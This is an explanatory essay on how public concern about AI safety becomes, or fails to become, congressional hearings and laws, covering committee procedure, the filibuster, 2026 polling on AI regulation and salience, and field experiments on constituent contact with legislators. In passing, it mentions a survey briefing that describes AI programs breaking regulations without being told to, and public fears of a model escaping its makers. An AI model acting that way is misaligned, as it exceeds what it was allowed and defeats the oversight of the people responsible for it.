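# Public Opinion, Constituent Pressure and Congressional Action on AI Safety

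## How public concern can become a hearing, and a hearing a law

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety is the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether because people misuse them or because they behave in ways their makers did not intend. Most Americans tell pollsters that they want the government to regulate AI. Congressional committees have held many hearings on the subject since 2023, but Congress has passed few laws about it.

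People who want more than hearings often try to work through constituents, the residents whom a legislator represents. Constituent contact is a call, letter, email or visit from a constituent to the legislator's office, and grassroots lobbying is an organised effort to produce it. Public concern becomes federal law through a series of decisions by different people. In simplified form, people first form an opinion, and the issue comes to matter when they vote. Some of them contact an office, and a member of Congress takes an interest. A committee then holds a hearing, and later a markup, a session in which it amends a bill and votes on whether to send it to the full chamber. Both chambers pass the bill and the president signs it. Congress can skip several of these steps, including the hearing, and members often take up a subject before any constituent has mentioned it.

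### From an opinion to a member's interest

Salience is how much an issue weighs with people when they vote or judge politicians, as distinct from what they think about it. The two don't always move together. In British survey data, Bevan, Jennings and Pickup, in *Problem detection in legislative oversight*, found a correlation of only 0.32 between how unsafe people felt walking after dark and how many named crime as a top national issue (a correlation of 1 would mean that the two rose and fell in step). People can stay just as afraid of crime but stop naming it because something else now worries them more. Similarly, a voter can favour strict rules for AI but choose a candidate on the cost of living. Voters themselves decide whether a concern becomes salient, and when one doesn't, the usual reason is competition from other worries.

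The constituent also makes the next decision, whether to contact an office. The legislator's staff then read and count the messages, generally setting aside those from people who live elsewhere. Political scientists have run field experiments on whether messages from constituents change what legislators do. A member who takes an interest can give a speech, write to a company or agency, or introduce a bill without anyone else's consent, but passing the bill requires many others to consent. Researchers use the term "institutional friction" for the number and difficulty of the approvals an action needs.

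Constituents elect one House member and two senators. From the hearing onward, the decisions are usually up to committee chairs and party leaders from other districts and states, so a constituent's own members can often only ask them to act.

### Committees and the power to schedule

Each chamber divides its work among standing committees, each with jurisdiction over certain subjects. When a House member introduces a bill, the Speaker, who leads the chamber, refers it to every committee with jurisdiction over part of it. In the Senate, a bill normally goes to a single committee. Neither chamber has a standing committee for AI. A bill about consumer products usually goes to the commerce committees, one about legal liability to the judiciary committees, and one about military systems to the armed services committees. Hearings on AI are easy to get because several chairs can each hold one without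 asking the others. The overlap also makes broad laws harder to pass, at least in the House, where a bill with several subjects may need several committees to approve it or waive their right to consider it.

Committee chairs come from the majority party. They decide which subjects get a hearing and when, invite most of the witnesses, and choose which bills go to markup. They share this agenda control with party leaders, who decide what reaches the floor of the full chamber. A chair can block a bill by leaving it off the schedule, which is how most bills end. Constituents then have no recorded vote showing who opposed the bill.

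The minority party has some rights in a hearing or markup, but it cannot make the chair hold one. Its members question witnesses, and once a hearing is under way they can insist on calling their own witnesses for at least a day. In a markup they can offer amendments, demand recorded votes and attach dissenting views to the committee's report. Three members may request a special meeting, but if the chair refuses, only a majority of the committee can call it. In the House, a discharge petition signed by 218 members takes a bill away from a committee and brings it to the floor, but to reach that number the minority needs some members of the majority to defy their own leaders.

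A hearing takes testimony from witnesses and does not itself change the law. Some hearings consider the text of a bill. Others investigate what an agency or company has done, sometimes with subpoenas, and others mainly publicise a problem. Lewallen, Theriault and Jones (2020), in *The Issue Dynamics of Congressional Capacity*, examined 21,830 hearings from 1971 to 2010, more than a third of all that Congress held in those years. They sorted them by whether they dealt with a problem, the way an existing policy was working, or a proposed solution such as a bill or regulation. Proposed solutions were the subject of 44 percent of the hearings. For science and technology the figure was 31 percent, and it fell by about four percentage points with each two-year Congress, the steepest fall on any issue. That category holds only 309 hearings, and the data stop well before Congress took up today's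 AI systems, so the figures describe past committee practice and are not a forecast. Still, constituents who ask for a hearing on a new technology, and get one, may find that the committee has no bill before it.

Even when a committee holds a hearing on a bill, it may examine the bill only lightly. Lewallen and colleagues describe a Senate Judiciary Committee hearing on a bill against human trafficking. Four senators and four advocates testified, all in favour, and none discussed the text in much detail. Democrats did not notice a provision restricting money for abortion until the bill was about to reach the floor in March 2015, and the Senate went through a round of largely partisan procedural votes before passing it 99–0. Congress can also pass a bill without a hearing. In 2017 Republican majorities took a rewrite of the tax code through both chambers in five weeks without a hearing on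 the bill itself.

At markup, a committee decides whether to send a bill to the full chamber. The chair presents a text, members vote on amendments, and a majority of the committee must be present for the final vote. Opponents can stop the bill by voting it down or by adding an amendment that drives away some of its supporters.

### Two chambers, sixty votes and a signature

In the House, the Speaker and the Rules Committee, which the Speaker's party controls, decide what comes to a vote and which amendments members may offer. A united majority can then pass "pretty much whatever it wants" (Phillips, 2026, *Senate Dems' brewing filibuster debate*).

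The Senate works differently because of the filibuster, in which a minority blocks a bill by refusing to end debate. Ending debate takes 60 votes, so 41 senators can stop a bill that a majority supports, as Mesa (2026) notes in *Chuck Schumer's Victory Preserves Democrats' Biggest Obstacle*. They no longer have to hold the floor and keep talking, since a senator can simply object. Most presidential nominees need only a simple majority, and so do budget reconciliation bills, which deal with taxes and spending. But Senate rules bar from reconciliation any provision whose effect on the budget is merely incidental, which would exclude most safety requirements for AI developers.

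The 60-vote threshold will still matter after the change of control in January 2027. Democrats will then hold 56 Senate seats (Greene, 2026, *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?*), so they will need at least four Republican votes to pass most bills. A simple majority of senators could overturn the threshold by setting a new precedent, but Democrats disagree about whether to do it. On December 1, 2026, Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer, who has not committed to either side, as their leader over Chris Van Hollen, who wanted to end the filibuster. Mesa reports thousands of calls to senators' offices in support of Van Hollen. The senators voted by secret ballot, so callers could not check how their own senator had voted.

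Both chambers must pass the same text, which the president can then sign or veto. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. For that reason, Independent Voter News' *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (2026) warns that even the most sweeping filibuster reform could achieve little until 2029, when President Trump's term ends.

A bill can run out of time and fail without anyone voting against it. A Congress lasts two years, and a bill that has not passed by the end lapses, so its sponsor must introduce it again and start over. Members leave Washington for most of August and for long stretches before elections. In the Senate, a single contested bill can take up most of a week because the rules impose waiting periods before and after the vote to end debate. Leaders therefore ration floor time, and sponsors try to attach their proposals to a bill that Congress can hardly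 avoid passing, such as the annual defence bill or a spending bill. This can work even for unpopular proposals. *Collective Representation in Congress* (Ansolabehere and Kuriwaki, 2025) describes how the House majority approved unpopular aid for Syrian rebels in 2014 by placing it in the general appropriations bill.

### Do hearings follow public concern?

Since 1956 the polling firm Gallup has regularly asked Americans to name the most important problem facing the country. The Policy Agendas Project, a research database, sorts the answers and the subjects of congressional hearings into the same list of topics, so researchers can compare them over decades. The political scientists Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner did so in 2004 and, according to *Who Leads?* (Barberá, Casas and colleagues, 2019), found high correlations between changes in the public's priorities and changes in the share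 of hearings on the economy, health, the environment and foreign trade.

Jones then extended the work with Heather Larsen-Price and John Wilkerson in the second paper of *Essays on Policy Dynamics* (2006). They compared the Gallup answers with nine channels of government activity, which they ranked by institutional friction. They expected the public's priorities to appear less clearly in actions that need more approvals, and they report that friction accounts for most of the pattern. For AI, this suggests that rising public concern would produce hearings well before statutes, and might never produce statutes.

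These are matches in attention, which are weaker than a match in policy. The researchers count how often Congress takes up a topic, regardless of the positions its members take. Ten hearings on how to shield AI companies from state regulation would raise the count as much as ten on how to restrain the companies. Jones and Baumgartner defend the measure by arguing that Congress cannot act on a matter it has not noticed, and that a legislature that followed the public on minor questions while ignoring the major ones would represent it badly. Both points are fair, but they show only that the public needs Congress's attention to get what it wants, not that it got what it wanted.

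A correlation also doesn't show which change came first. Baumgartner and colleagues give the example of crime in the late 1960s. Press coverage, the share of Americans naming crime as the top problem, and the number of hearings rose together as riots spread through American cities. Congress passed a major crime law in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Baumgartner and colleagues conclude that nobody can identify any of the three trends as the primary cause, because each reinforced the others.

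Bevan and colleagues tested a rival explanation, that committees and the public both react to the same worsening conditions. They took quarterly counts of US hearings from 1956 to 2011 and left out hearings on bills and budgets, which kept the kind of hearing with the least friction. For each issue they estimated

$$\Delta A_t = \alpha_0 + \alpha_1 A_{t-1} + \beta_0 \Delta P_t + \beta_1 P_{t-1} + \beta_2 \Delta O_t + \beta_3 O_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

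where *A* is the number of hearings in quarter *t*, *P* is an indicator of how bad the problem is (fuel prices, for example), *O* is the share of people naming the issue as the most important problem, Δ means the change since the previous quarter, and ε is whatever the model leaves unexplained. The coefficients β₀ and β₂ give the immediate effects of conditions and of opinion. The long-run effects are −β₁/α₁ and −β₃/α₁. Because both *P* and *O* are in the equation, the authors can ask whether opinion predicts hearings once they have allowed for the state of the problem.

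On all four US issues studied (the economy, health, energy and transport), the problem indicator predicted hearings. Public priorities predicted them for the economy and energy but not for health. Gallup had no usable series for transport, probably because so few people name it as a priority. Where public priorities did predict hearings, the effect was modest. A one-standard-deviation rise in the public priority of energy was associated with about 2.4 more energy hearings in the long run, compared with 1.4 for a one-standard-deviation rise in the price of fuel oil. In UK parliamentary committee reports from 1997 to 2014, problem indicators predicted attention to three of six issues, and rising public concern did not increase attention to any of them.

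Committees follow the danger from AI through news, because no quarterly index measures it. That news includes focusing events, which are sudden, visible incidents that draw attention to a problem. A hearing that follows such an event may be a response to angry constituents, or members may be responding directly to the same news coverage the public saw.

Monthly polls are too coarse to show whether legislators follow the public or lead it, so Barberá and colleagues used Twitter. They collected the tweets that members of Congress sent in 2013 and 2014 and identified 100 topics with software that groups words often used together. They then tested whether a rise in a topic among the public predicted a later rise among legislators, or the reverse. Legislators followed more than they led, even when the analysis accounted for the media's influence. They mainly followed their own party's supporters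 and, to a lesser extent, citizens who pay close attention to politics, with little sign that they followed the general public. The researchers call the analysis descriptive because an unmeasured cause could have moved both sides. Tweeting also takes a politician very little effort, so the pattern may not extend to hearings. If it does, a grassroots campaign that reaches a member's own voters has better prospects than one that reaches the district at large.

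### How often the outcome matches majority opinion

Whether Congress passes the bills the public supports is a harder test of its responsiveness than whether it pays attention to the public's concerns. Ansolabehere and Kuriwaki used a survey that asked Americans each year about five to seven important bills, with about 20,000 respondents in odd years and 60,000 in even ones. It covered 103 bills between 2006 and 2022. They counted a match when a majority supported a bill and Congress passed it, or when a majority did not support it and Congress did not pass it.

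Congress matched the majority on 55 percent of the bills. Most mismatches were failures to act. About a third of the 103 were popular bills that did not pass, while only about one in nine was an unpopular bill that did. The authors then compared the chambers on the 95 bills that needed the approval of both:

| | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Popular bills passed | 60 of 69 (87%) | 37 of 69 (54%) |
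| Unpopular bills not passed | 13 of 26 (50%) | 17 of 26 (65%) |
| All outcomes that matched majority opinion | 73 of 95 (77%) | 54 of 95 (57%) |

The House passed 22 bills on which the Senate never voted, and a majority of the public supported 19 of them. Ansolabehere and Kuriwaki blame the Senate's failure to pass popular bills more on the filibuster and party conflict than on the equal weight it gives to small states, which some critics blame. They found that nationally popular bills almost always had majority support in most states as well. After 2011, every bill that passed with overall public support but divided Democratic and Republican voters went through budget reconciliation.

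Popular bills often failed even when they did not divide the two parties' voters, and this finding should worry advocates of AI regulation most. Congress passed 56 percent of the 27 bills in this group. It passed close to two thirds when one party controlled both chambers and about four in ten when control was split. Between 2019 and 2021 the House passed bills on background checks for gun buyers, drug prices and equal pay for women, each supported by more than 80 percent of Republican voters and more than 90 percent of Democratic voters. All three failed in the Republican-controlled Senate.

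By this measure, the Congress that meets in January 2027, with Democrats controlling both chambers, offers better odds than a divided one. But the study offers little evidence about the president's influence. Only one of the 103 bills was vetoed, but leaders have little reason to spend floor time on a bill they expect the president to reject, and the veto count leaves out bills they never bring up.

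All 103 bills in the survey were also already prominent. A proposal that no chair scheduled and no newspaper covered had almost no chance of being included. Ansolabehere and Kuriwaki suspect that a count of everything before Congress would show a closer match with public opinion, since so much of its business is uncontroversial, but they acknowledge that narrow interests may beat the public in disputes that few voters follow. An AI bill that companies oppose and most voters have never heard of would be one of these disputes, and nobody knows how many there are.

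The survey questions listed what each bill would do, and this affected the answers. Only 12 percent of respondents supported every provision of the 2017 tax bill when asked about each one separately, yet 56 percent of the same people preferred the whole package to existing law. A pollster who asks whether the government should regulate AI, without naming a bill or its provisions, is measuring a less specific opinion than either of those figures represents.

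## What Americans say about AI, and how much it affects their votes

In 2026 polls, roughly two thirds or more of Americans support regulating AI and about half say they are worried about it, but no more than 3 percent name it as the most important problem or issue. Support here means choosing the stricter answer to a policy question. Pollsters usually measure salience by asking people to name the country's most important problem or the one issue that will decide their vote.

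### Support for regulation and a slower pace

Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania asked one of the more neutral questions, whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* reports that 65 percent chose "too little", including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans. In October 2026 an Ipsos poll for Reuters found that most voters thought the Trump administration and Congress were not taking the risks of AI seriously enough, according to Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026). Most also wanted new regulations.

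Questions about speed produce similar majorities. The AP-NORC Center, a joint venture of the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, surveyed 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28, 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent thought AI was developing too quickly, 8 percent too slowly, and about a quarter at the right pace. Seven months earlier, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* reported 63 percent for too quickly, 2 percent for too slowly and 19 percent for about right, with 16 percent not sure. AP-NORC's three answers add up to almost 100 percent, so very few of its respondents can have been recorded as unsure. If opinion changed little between the surveys, most people without a firm view picked "about right" or "too slow" when they had to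 choose, and the majority for "too quickly" doesn't depend on them.

In the first days of December 2026, Transformer, a publication on AI policy, released its own poll on an AI slowdown. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) summarises the result as voters wanting the next president to back one. Like the questions on speed, the poll measures support, not how much the issue matters to voters.

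Support also holds up when people have to choose between policies. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, a group that favours regulation, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on options for governing advanced AI. The institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that mandatory safety and security standards beat every alternative, and that 86 percent of voters surveyed wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems.

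Preemption is when a federal rule overrides state laws on the same subject. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of AI* (2026) describes "overwhelming bipartisan opposition" to it in three surveys of voters between June and November 2025. Voters who want AI regulated apparently don't want the federal government to override the rules that states have already made.

### How worried people are, and about what

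Pew regularly asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52 percent of 3,488 adults were more concerned and 9 percent were more excited. The figures were 50 and 10 percent a year earlier, a difference small enough to be sampling error.

AI ranked in the middle of a list of economic concerns in a July 2026 Pew survey. Daniller, Cerda and colleagues (2026) report in *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* that 49 percent of 3,554 adults were very concerned about AI's role in the economy. More were very concerned about the prices of gasoline (56 percent) and electricity (54 percent), and large majorities were very concerned about the costs of health care, food and housing. Fewer were very concerned about people being unable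 to find work (44 percent).

Most Americans expect AI to cost jobs. Seven in ten said so in Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released in March, as did a majority of the 2,064 adults CBS News and YouGov surveyed in May. Majorities also think AI will put their personal information at risk, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). According to Stokel-Walker's *Where the candidates stand on AI* (2026), Americans are also arguing about AI in connection with children's education, neighbourhood surveillance and the data centres that house AI computers, which many voters connect with their electricity bills.

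AI safety in the narrow sense means keeping people in control of advanced systems and preventing catastrophic harm. In the AP-NORC survey, about eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). These answers don't establish that the public cares as much about AI safety in this sense as about jobs, because "human control" can mean different things. Someone picturing a model that escapes its makers could give the same answer as someone picturing a bank clerk who can overrule a computer's decision on a loan.

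A question about superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, comes closer to what safety researchers worry about. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a poll in which over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligence, a smaller majority than the one for keeping AI under human control.

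Few pollsters let people name their own worry about AI, so it's hard to say which worry comes to mind first. The Associated Press interviewed a Minnesota truck driver whose top worry was losing his job, and who described self-driving trucks running on the interstate day and night. He also brought up *The Terminator*, the film in which machines turn on humanity, and said there was nothing he could do to control what happened. He is only one respondent, but his answers show how a person can fear both job loss and hostile machines without expecting politics to help with either.

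### How few people call AI the most important issue

In a long-running series, Gallup asks, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?", records the answers in respondents' own words and sorts them into categories (Gallup, 2026). AI has no category of its own in the monthly tables of Gallup's *Most Important Problem* from April to September 2026, and the nearest category, the advancement of computers and technology, never rose above 1 percent. By this measure, committees were holding hearings on AI well before the public ranked it as a priority.

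Other open questions give much the same result. In February 2026, Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 2,000 registered voters to name the most important political issue in a few words. The economy led with 31 percent, and AI did not appear on the published list, which included climate at 1 percent. In October, the *New York Times* and Siena counted AI and data centres together, and less than 0.5 percent of voters named either as the issue that would decide their vote. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that figure and a slightly higher one for battleground states, still under 1 percent. It also reports that 3 percent of voters in a Reuters/Ipsos poll picked AI as the most important problem facing the country.

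Far more people say AI matters to them when they are asked about it directly than when they have to rank it against other issues. Stokel-Walker cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll, published on Election Day, in which 42 percent of registered voters called limiting the construction of AI data centres "very important" or the most important issue to them. Harbath's *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* reports that 81 percent consider a candidate's plan on AI important.

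| What respondents had to do | Share for AI | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Name the issue deciding their vote, in their own words (October 2026) | Under 0.5% | Hashim and colleagues |
| Name the country's top problem, in their own words (April to September 2026) | 1% at most, for computers and technology | Gallup |
| Pick the country's top problem (October 2026) | 3% | Hashim and colleagues |
| Rate the importance of limiting AI data centres (November 2026) | 42% very or most important | Stokel-Walker |
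| Rate the importance of 2028 candidates having a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection | 81% essential or important | Harbath |

Only the first three rows measure salience, because AI competes with other issues only in those questions. The last two show that people don't dismiss the subject when someone raises it. Harbath's question also combines two topics, so a voter who cares about jobs but has no opinion on regulation would naturally answer "important".

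The trend through 2026 is upwards, but it starts near zero and the way polls measure it keeps changing. When Reuters/Ipsos asked about the most important problem in August, the published answers had no line for AI (Ipsos, 2026), so some of the 3 percent in October may come from adding one. *Americans See Health Care Costs, Deficit, Inflation as Big Problems* (Gracia and Shepard, 2026) reports on Pew's April list of 13 national problems, which did not include AI either.

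Hashim and colleagues point out that AI ranked above education in the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, and above crime, gun policy and racism in the battleground poll. Such rankings are unreliable when few people choose each issue, because a few respondents can move an issue several places. In an August Reuters/Ipsos survey, education, crime and the environment each drew 2 percent, and the margin of error was almost 3 points.

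A better reason to think that the low figures understate AI's influence is that the question allows only one answer. Someone who fears losing a job to AI may say "jobs", which Ipsos files under "Economy, unemployment, and jobs", the top category at 22 percent. Hashim and colleagues suggest that AI feeds into voters' broader concerns about corruption, job loss and electricity bills. If they are right, AI already affects some votes without appearing in the poll's count. But a legislator can respond to worries about jobs or bills with a policy that has nothing to do with AI safety.

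### How the wording changes the answer

Two polls from September 2026 are hard to reconcile. On September 10, Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reported that 68 percent of voters supported a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Six days later, *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported that half of voters in another survey thought AI was moving too fast. The second figure is 18 points lower than the first, but it should be at least as high, since anyone who wants a pause presumably thinks AI is moving too fast.

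Differences between the two samples may explain part of the gap, and agreement bias probably explains some of the rest. Some respondents agree with whatever an interviewer proposes, because agreeing is polite or easier than thinking of an objection. They will say yes when asked whether they support a bill, but a question that offers "too fast", "too slow" and "about right" gives them no proposal to agree with. Results on that kind of question still vary, from one half in Gold to 71 percent in a May 2026 survey that YouGov (2026) cites. The AP-NORC and Pew figures fall between these and are safer to use than the 68 percent.

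The AI Policy Institute makes people choose between policies, which removes most agreement bias but doesn't necessarily tell them each policy's downsides. When a question leaves out the downsides of a rule, the rule is easy to support, because someone who picks "safety" over "innovation" gives up nothing they can picture. It is therefore unsurprising that *Trump and AI* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters in mid-September, found that 76 percent put safety first and 12 percent innovation.

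A Fox News poll in December 2025 did mention a downside of caution. It asked voters to choose between careful development to manage risks and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China, and eight in ten chose careful development. This is some of the best evidence that support for caution is real. But the downside was a national one, and slightly under half of adults in the AP-NORC survey rated competing with China as highly important. The choice would be harder if safety tests meant higher prices or slower medical progress.

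The same Fox poll found less agreement about who should oversee AI. Tech companies got 28 percent, state governments 26 percent, Congress 24 percent and the president 11 percent. Respondents could give only one answer, so these results don't show that voters reject federal regulation. In total, 61 percent chose some part of government, but they disagreed about which. An advocate can tell a member of Congress that eight in ten voters want AI developed carefully, but only about one in four chose Congress to oversee it.

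Some researchers try to make up for people's limited knowledge of AI by briefing them before they answer. The August 2025 questionnaire of the Program for Public Consultation (2025) cites research on AI's effect on economic growth and also lists faults, such as AI programs that broke regulations without being told to or treated some groups unfairly. Answers given after such a briefing are better informed, but they are a less reliable guide to the views of ordinary voters, who haven't read it.

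### Democrats and Republicans

Majorities in both parties want more caution on AI, and the parties differ little on general questions. In May 2026, 83 percent of Democrats and 77 percent of Republicans told Fox News that protecting the public interest should come first. *Trump and AI* found that 80 percent of Democrats and 73 percent of Republicans put safety first.

The parties differ more in how they feel about the technology. Fox News found in April 2026 that 53 percent of Republicans had a favourable opinion of AI, while 61 percent of Democrats had an unfavourable one. In the AP-NORC survey, Republicans gave more weight to economic growth and competition with China, and Democrats to limiting environmental harm. They disagree most clearly about working with other countries, which matters for any plan to slow frontier AI by treaty. About six in ten Democrats told Fox in May that the United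 States should coordinate AI rules with other countries, while about six in ten Republicans said it should act alone.

The partisan gap over the speed of AI's advance may be growing. In the Economist/YouGov poll of May 29 to June 1, 71 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans said that AI was advancing too quickly, a gap of 5 points. In AP-NORC's late September survey, the figures were 76 and 54 percent, a gap of 22 points. Between the two surveys, leaders of AI companies called for a slowdown and President Trump opposed it, and some Republican voters may have followed him. But the pollsters and wording also differed, and two surveys are too few to establish a trend. If the gap is real, it would make it harder to win the Republican votes that most AI bills will need in the Senate.

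Neither party has gained much trust on AI. In the AP-NORC survey, 23 percent of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 percent the Republicans, and 39 percent neither. In Pew's July survey, 51 percent agreed with neither party's AI policies. The Washington Times (2026) reported a similar view of the parties among voters in an early March NBC News poll, in which 57 percent thought the drawbacks of AI outweighed its benefits.

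### Weakly held opinion, or demand without an outlet?

Opinion on AI may be broad but weakly held, with people giving pollsters the cautious answer and then voting on other issues. The salience figures support this reading, and so do the answers about President Trump's record on AI. In the AP-NORC survey, 31 percent of adults approved of his handling of AI and 67 percent disapproved, which leaves almost nobody without a view. *Trump and AI* offered "not sure" as an answer, and 19 percent approved, 52 percent disapproved and 29 percent were not sure. Among Republicans, 42 percent were not sure. Many respondents had no settled opinion even though that survey covered likely voters, who generally follow politics more closely than other adults.

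The other reading is that voters do want strict rules for AI but can't express this through their votes. In a congressional race with two candidates, they may find that neither offers such rules, or that neither is believable. The large shares who trust neither party fit this account. So does the steady majority for a slower pace across pollsters and months, since people with no real opinion would probably answer less consistently. Salience polls can't show which reading is right, because an issue on which the candidates don't differ can't decide a vote, however strongly people feel about it.

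*A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) counts 41 local and state ballot measures on data centres in November 2026, and all but one went against the data centres. Those voters were deciding about construction near their homes, with visible consequences for land, power and taxes. Nobody has yet put a rule on testing frontier AI models to a similar vote.

How much AI affects votes probably depends on the issue. There is good evidence of real public demand for action on data centres. On frontier AI safety, people consistently prefer caution, but there is little sign so far that many would give up something else they want to get it. Even a small group might be enough to influence elections. Hashim and colleagues note that gun safety and abortion have never been top-five issues for most voters, yet people who vote only on one of them can swing elections. The less than 0.5 percent who name AI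 or data centres may be an early version of such a group, but it would have to grow considerably, and it includes both people who fear superintelligence and people who object to a data centre.

Voters' views on AI are easier to measure than how well members of Congress know those views, but campaign spending gives an indirect indication. According to Hashim and colleagues, technology and AI ranked sixth among the subjects of Democratic advertising in 2026, just behind foreign policy. The House Democrats' campaign committee mentioned AI and data centres in its messaging in almost half of the key battleground races, focusing on Republicans who had backed tax breaks for data centre developers. One Montana ad featured a safety researcher warning that AI might cause human extinction, but the committee's emphasis suggests that its strategists see data centres and their cost as the part of the issue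 that affects votes.

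## What happens when constituents contact legislators

Members of Congress rarely poll their constituents about policy. According to *Conducting the Heavenly Chorus* (2021), a study of how congressional offices gauge public opinion, they rely instead on interest groups and on the constituents who write, call or turn up. Ordinary records make it hard to tell whether those messages change anything. Advocacy groups concentrate on legislators they might persuade and bills that might pass, so a legislator who gets many messages and then votes yes may have been leaning that way already. In *Constituent pressure may be more effective than lobbying*, Smith, a former Missouri state senator, found that constituent contacts seemed to have a substantial effect on legislation, while campaign contributions had no statistically significant effect. But his study has the same problem, because it looked at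 contacts that people had chosen to make.

Researchers can avoid the problem by choosing at random which legislators will hear from constituents. The contacted legislators should then resemble the others, apart from chance differences, so a gap between the two groups' later votes probably comes from the contact. The experiments on votes described below all took place in state legislatures.

### Emails in New Hampshire and calls in Michigan

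Daniel Bergan of Michigan State University published the earliest of these experiments in 2009. He worked with Clean Air Works for New Hampshire, a coalition that wanted smoke-free workplaces and asked its supporters to email their legislators. Bergan randomly assigned 120 legislators to receive the emails or to a control group, then compared the groups' records on two pivotal votes (Magee 2020, *Experiments in Advocacy*). The targeted legislators received about three emails each on average and were about 20 percentage points more likely to vote the coalition's way.

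Twenty points is a large effect for three emails, but the estimate is imprecise. If the two groups were equal in size and the votes were close, the 95 percent margin of error on a simple comparison of 120 legislators would be about 18 points, so the true effect could be near zero or near 40 points. Adjusting for party and past votes can narrow that range, but the estimate is still too uncertain to plan a campaign around. Bergan expected other methods to do better. In the conclusion to his paper, reprinted in Better Democracy NZ's *Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?* (2009), he cites polls in which legislators report paying more attention to phone calls and visits than to emails.

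The subject and dates suggest that the bill was a ban on smoking in restaurants and bars. It passed the state House 189–156 in March 2006 and then failed in the state Senate by one vote (The Dartmouth, *N.H. smoking ban fails by single vote*, 2006). A similar bill passed a year later, after voters replaced three senators who opposed it, according to Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *New Hampshire’s Smoke-Free Law is…*. The group is not a neutral source, since its political arm campaigned in those elections. If this was the bill in the experiment, the emails may have won votes but not enough to pass the ban, which took a change of senators.

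Bergan and Richard Cole then tested phone calls in a study published in 2015. In 2011 the School-Community Health Alliance of Michigan was campaigning for a bill to require every public school district to adopt a policy against bullying. The bill was named after Matt Epling, a Michigan teenager who had killed himself after older students assaulted him. Bergan and Cole sorted all 148 state legislators by party, chamber and record on earlier bullying bills to make the comparison groups similar. They then randomly assigned each legislator to receive no calls or a target of 22, 33 or 65 calls.

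The calls came from real constituents, though few would have called unprompted. According to Bergan, a consulting firm phoned people in the district, read them a short description of the bill and asked whether they would tell their legislator to support it. The firm then connected those who agreed directly to the legislator's office. Legislators assigned any calls were 11 to 12 percentage points more likely to support the bill on the final vote than those assigned none.

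The number of calls made no detectable difference beyond that. Bergan suggests that state legislators hear from constituents so seldom on most issues that a handful of calls may be enough. This is plausible, but the experiment was too small to establish it. If the four groups were equal in size, each had 37 members, and one legislator changing sides would move a group's support by almost 3 points. The experiment could easily have missed an extra effect of 5 points from 65 calls. Bergan also found that the calls worked equally well on Republicans and Democrats, and in safe and competitive districts, but the experiment could easily have missed differences there too.

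Bergan notes that the bill got little press coverage and that the parties had not taken clear positions on it, and he expects smaller effects on more prominent and polarising issues. The legislators also heard mostly from one side. At least one conservative Christian group opposed the bill, but nobody was connecting that group's supporters to the same offices. AI bills in Congress resemble the Michigan bill in that few voters rank the subject as a priority and neither party has a settled position, but they attract heavy press coverage and well-funded opponents.

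### Telling legislators what their district thinks

A call can show a legislator that a constituent cares about a bill, and it can also hint at what the whole district thinks. Butler and Nickerson (2011), in *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, tested the effect of information about district opinion alone. They surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans about spending proposals that the governor had put to a special session in summer 2008, then gave a randomly chosen half of the state's legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote in line with local opinion. New Mexico has only 112 legislators, so both groups were small.

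The treatment differs from an advocacy campaign because the survey may find that most voters disagree with the group that paid for it. But if most voters share the group's position, the group can use the survey to show a legislator more than the views of a few callers.

Legislators talk to each other, which complicates these comparisons. If someone in the informed half passed the survey results to a colleague in the other half, the two halves would vote more alike and the experiment would understate the effect. Coppock (2015), in *Information Spillovers*, reanalysed the New Mexico data to account for this sharing and estimated a total effect nearly twice as large. He then found a coding error in some of his results and published a correction (Coppock 2016). Sharing remains a reasonable concern, but the "nearly twice" figure is not reliable. Sharing could also have affected the New Hampshire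 and Michigan experiments in the same way.

However, in a field experiment for his dissertation, *Understanding and Reducing Bias among Political and Social Elites*, Kalla (2018) found that most state legislators did not care about learning public opinion. He argues that they misperceive it as a result. This finding is compatible with the earlier one if legislators who don't look for polls still use one that arrives shortly before a vote on the same question.

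### When a lobbyist makes the case

If contact works because it comes from voters, the same request should carry less weight when it comes from someone else. Yan tested this in 2020 by comparing calls from constituents with calls from an interest group's staff. According to the summary in *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023), a staff member's call made state legislators no more likely to support the group's bill, while there was "some evidence" that constituents' calls persuaded them. This is the most direct comparison available, but the evidence that constituents' calls worked is weaker than the evidence that staff calls did not.

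Camp and colleagues ran four experiments to test whether lobbyists can win legislators' support by supplying expertise. Working with three lobbyists in two states, they randomly chose which legislators would get research on which pending bills or budget items, then checked whether the legislators publicly backed those proposals. The effects below are in percentage points.

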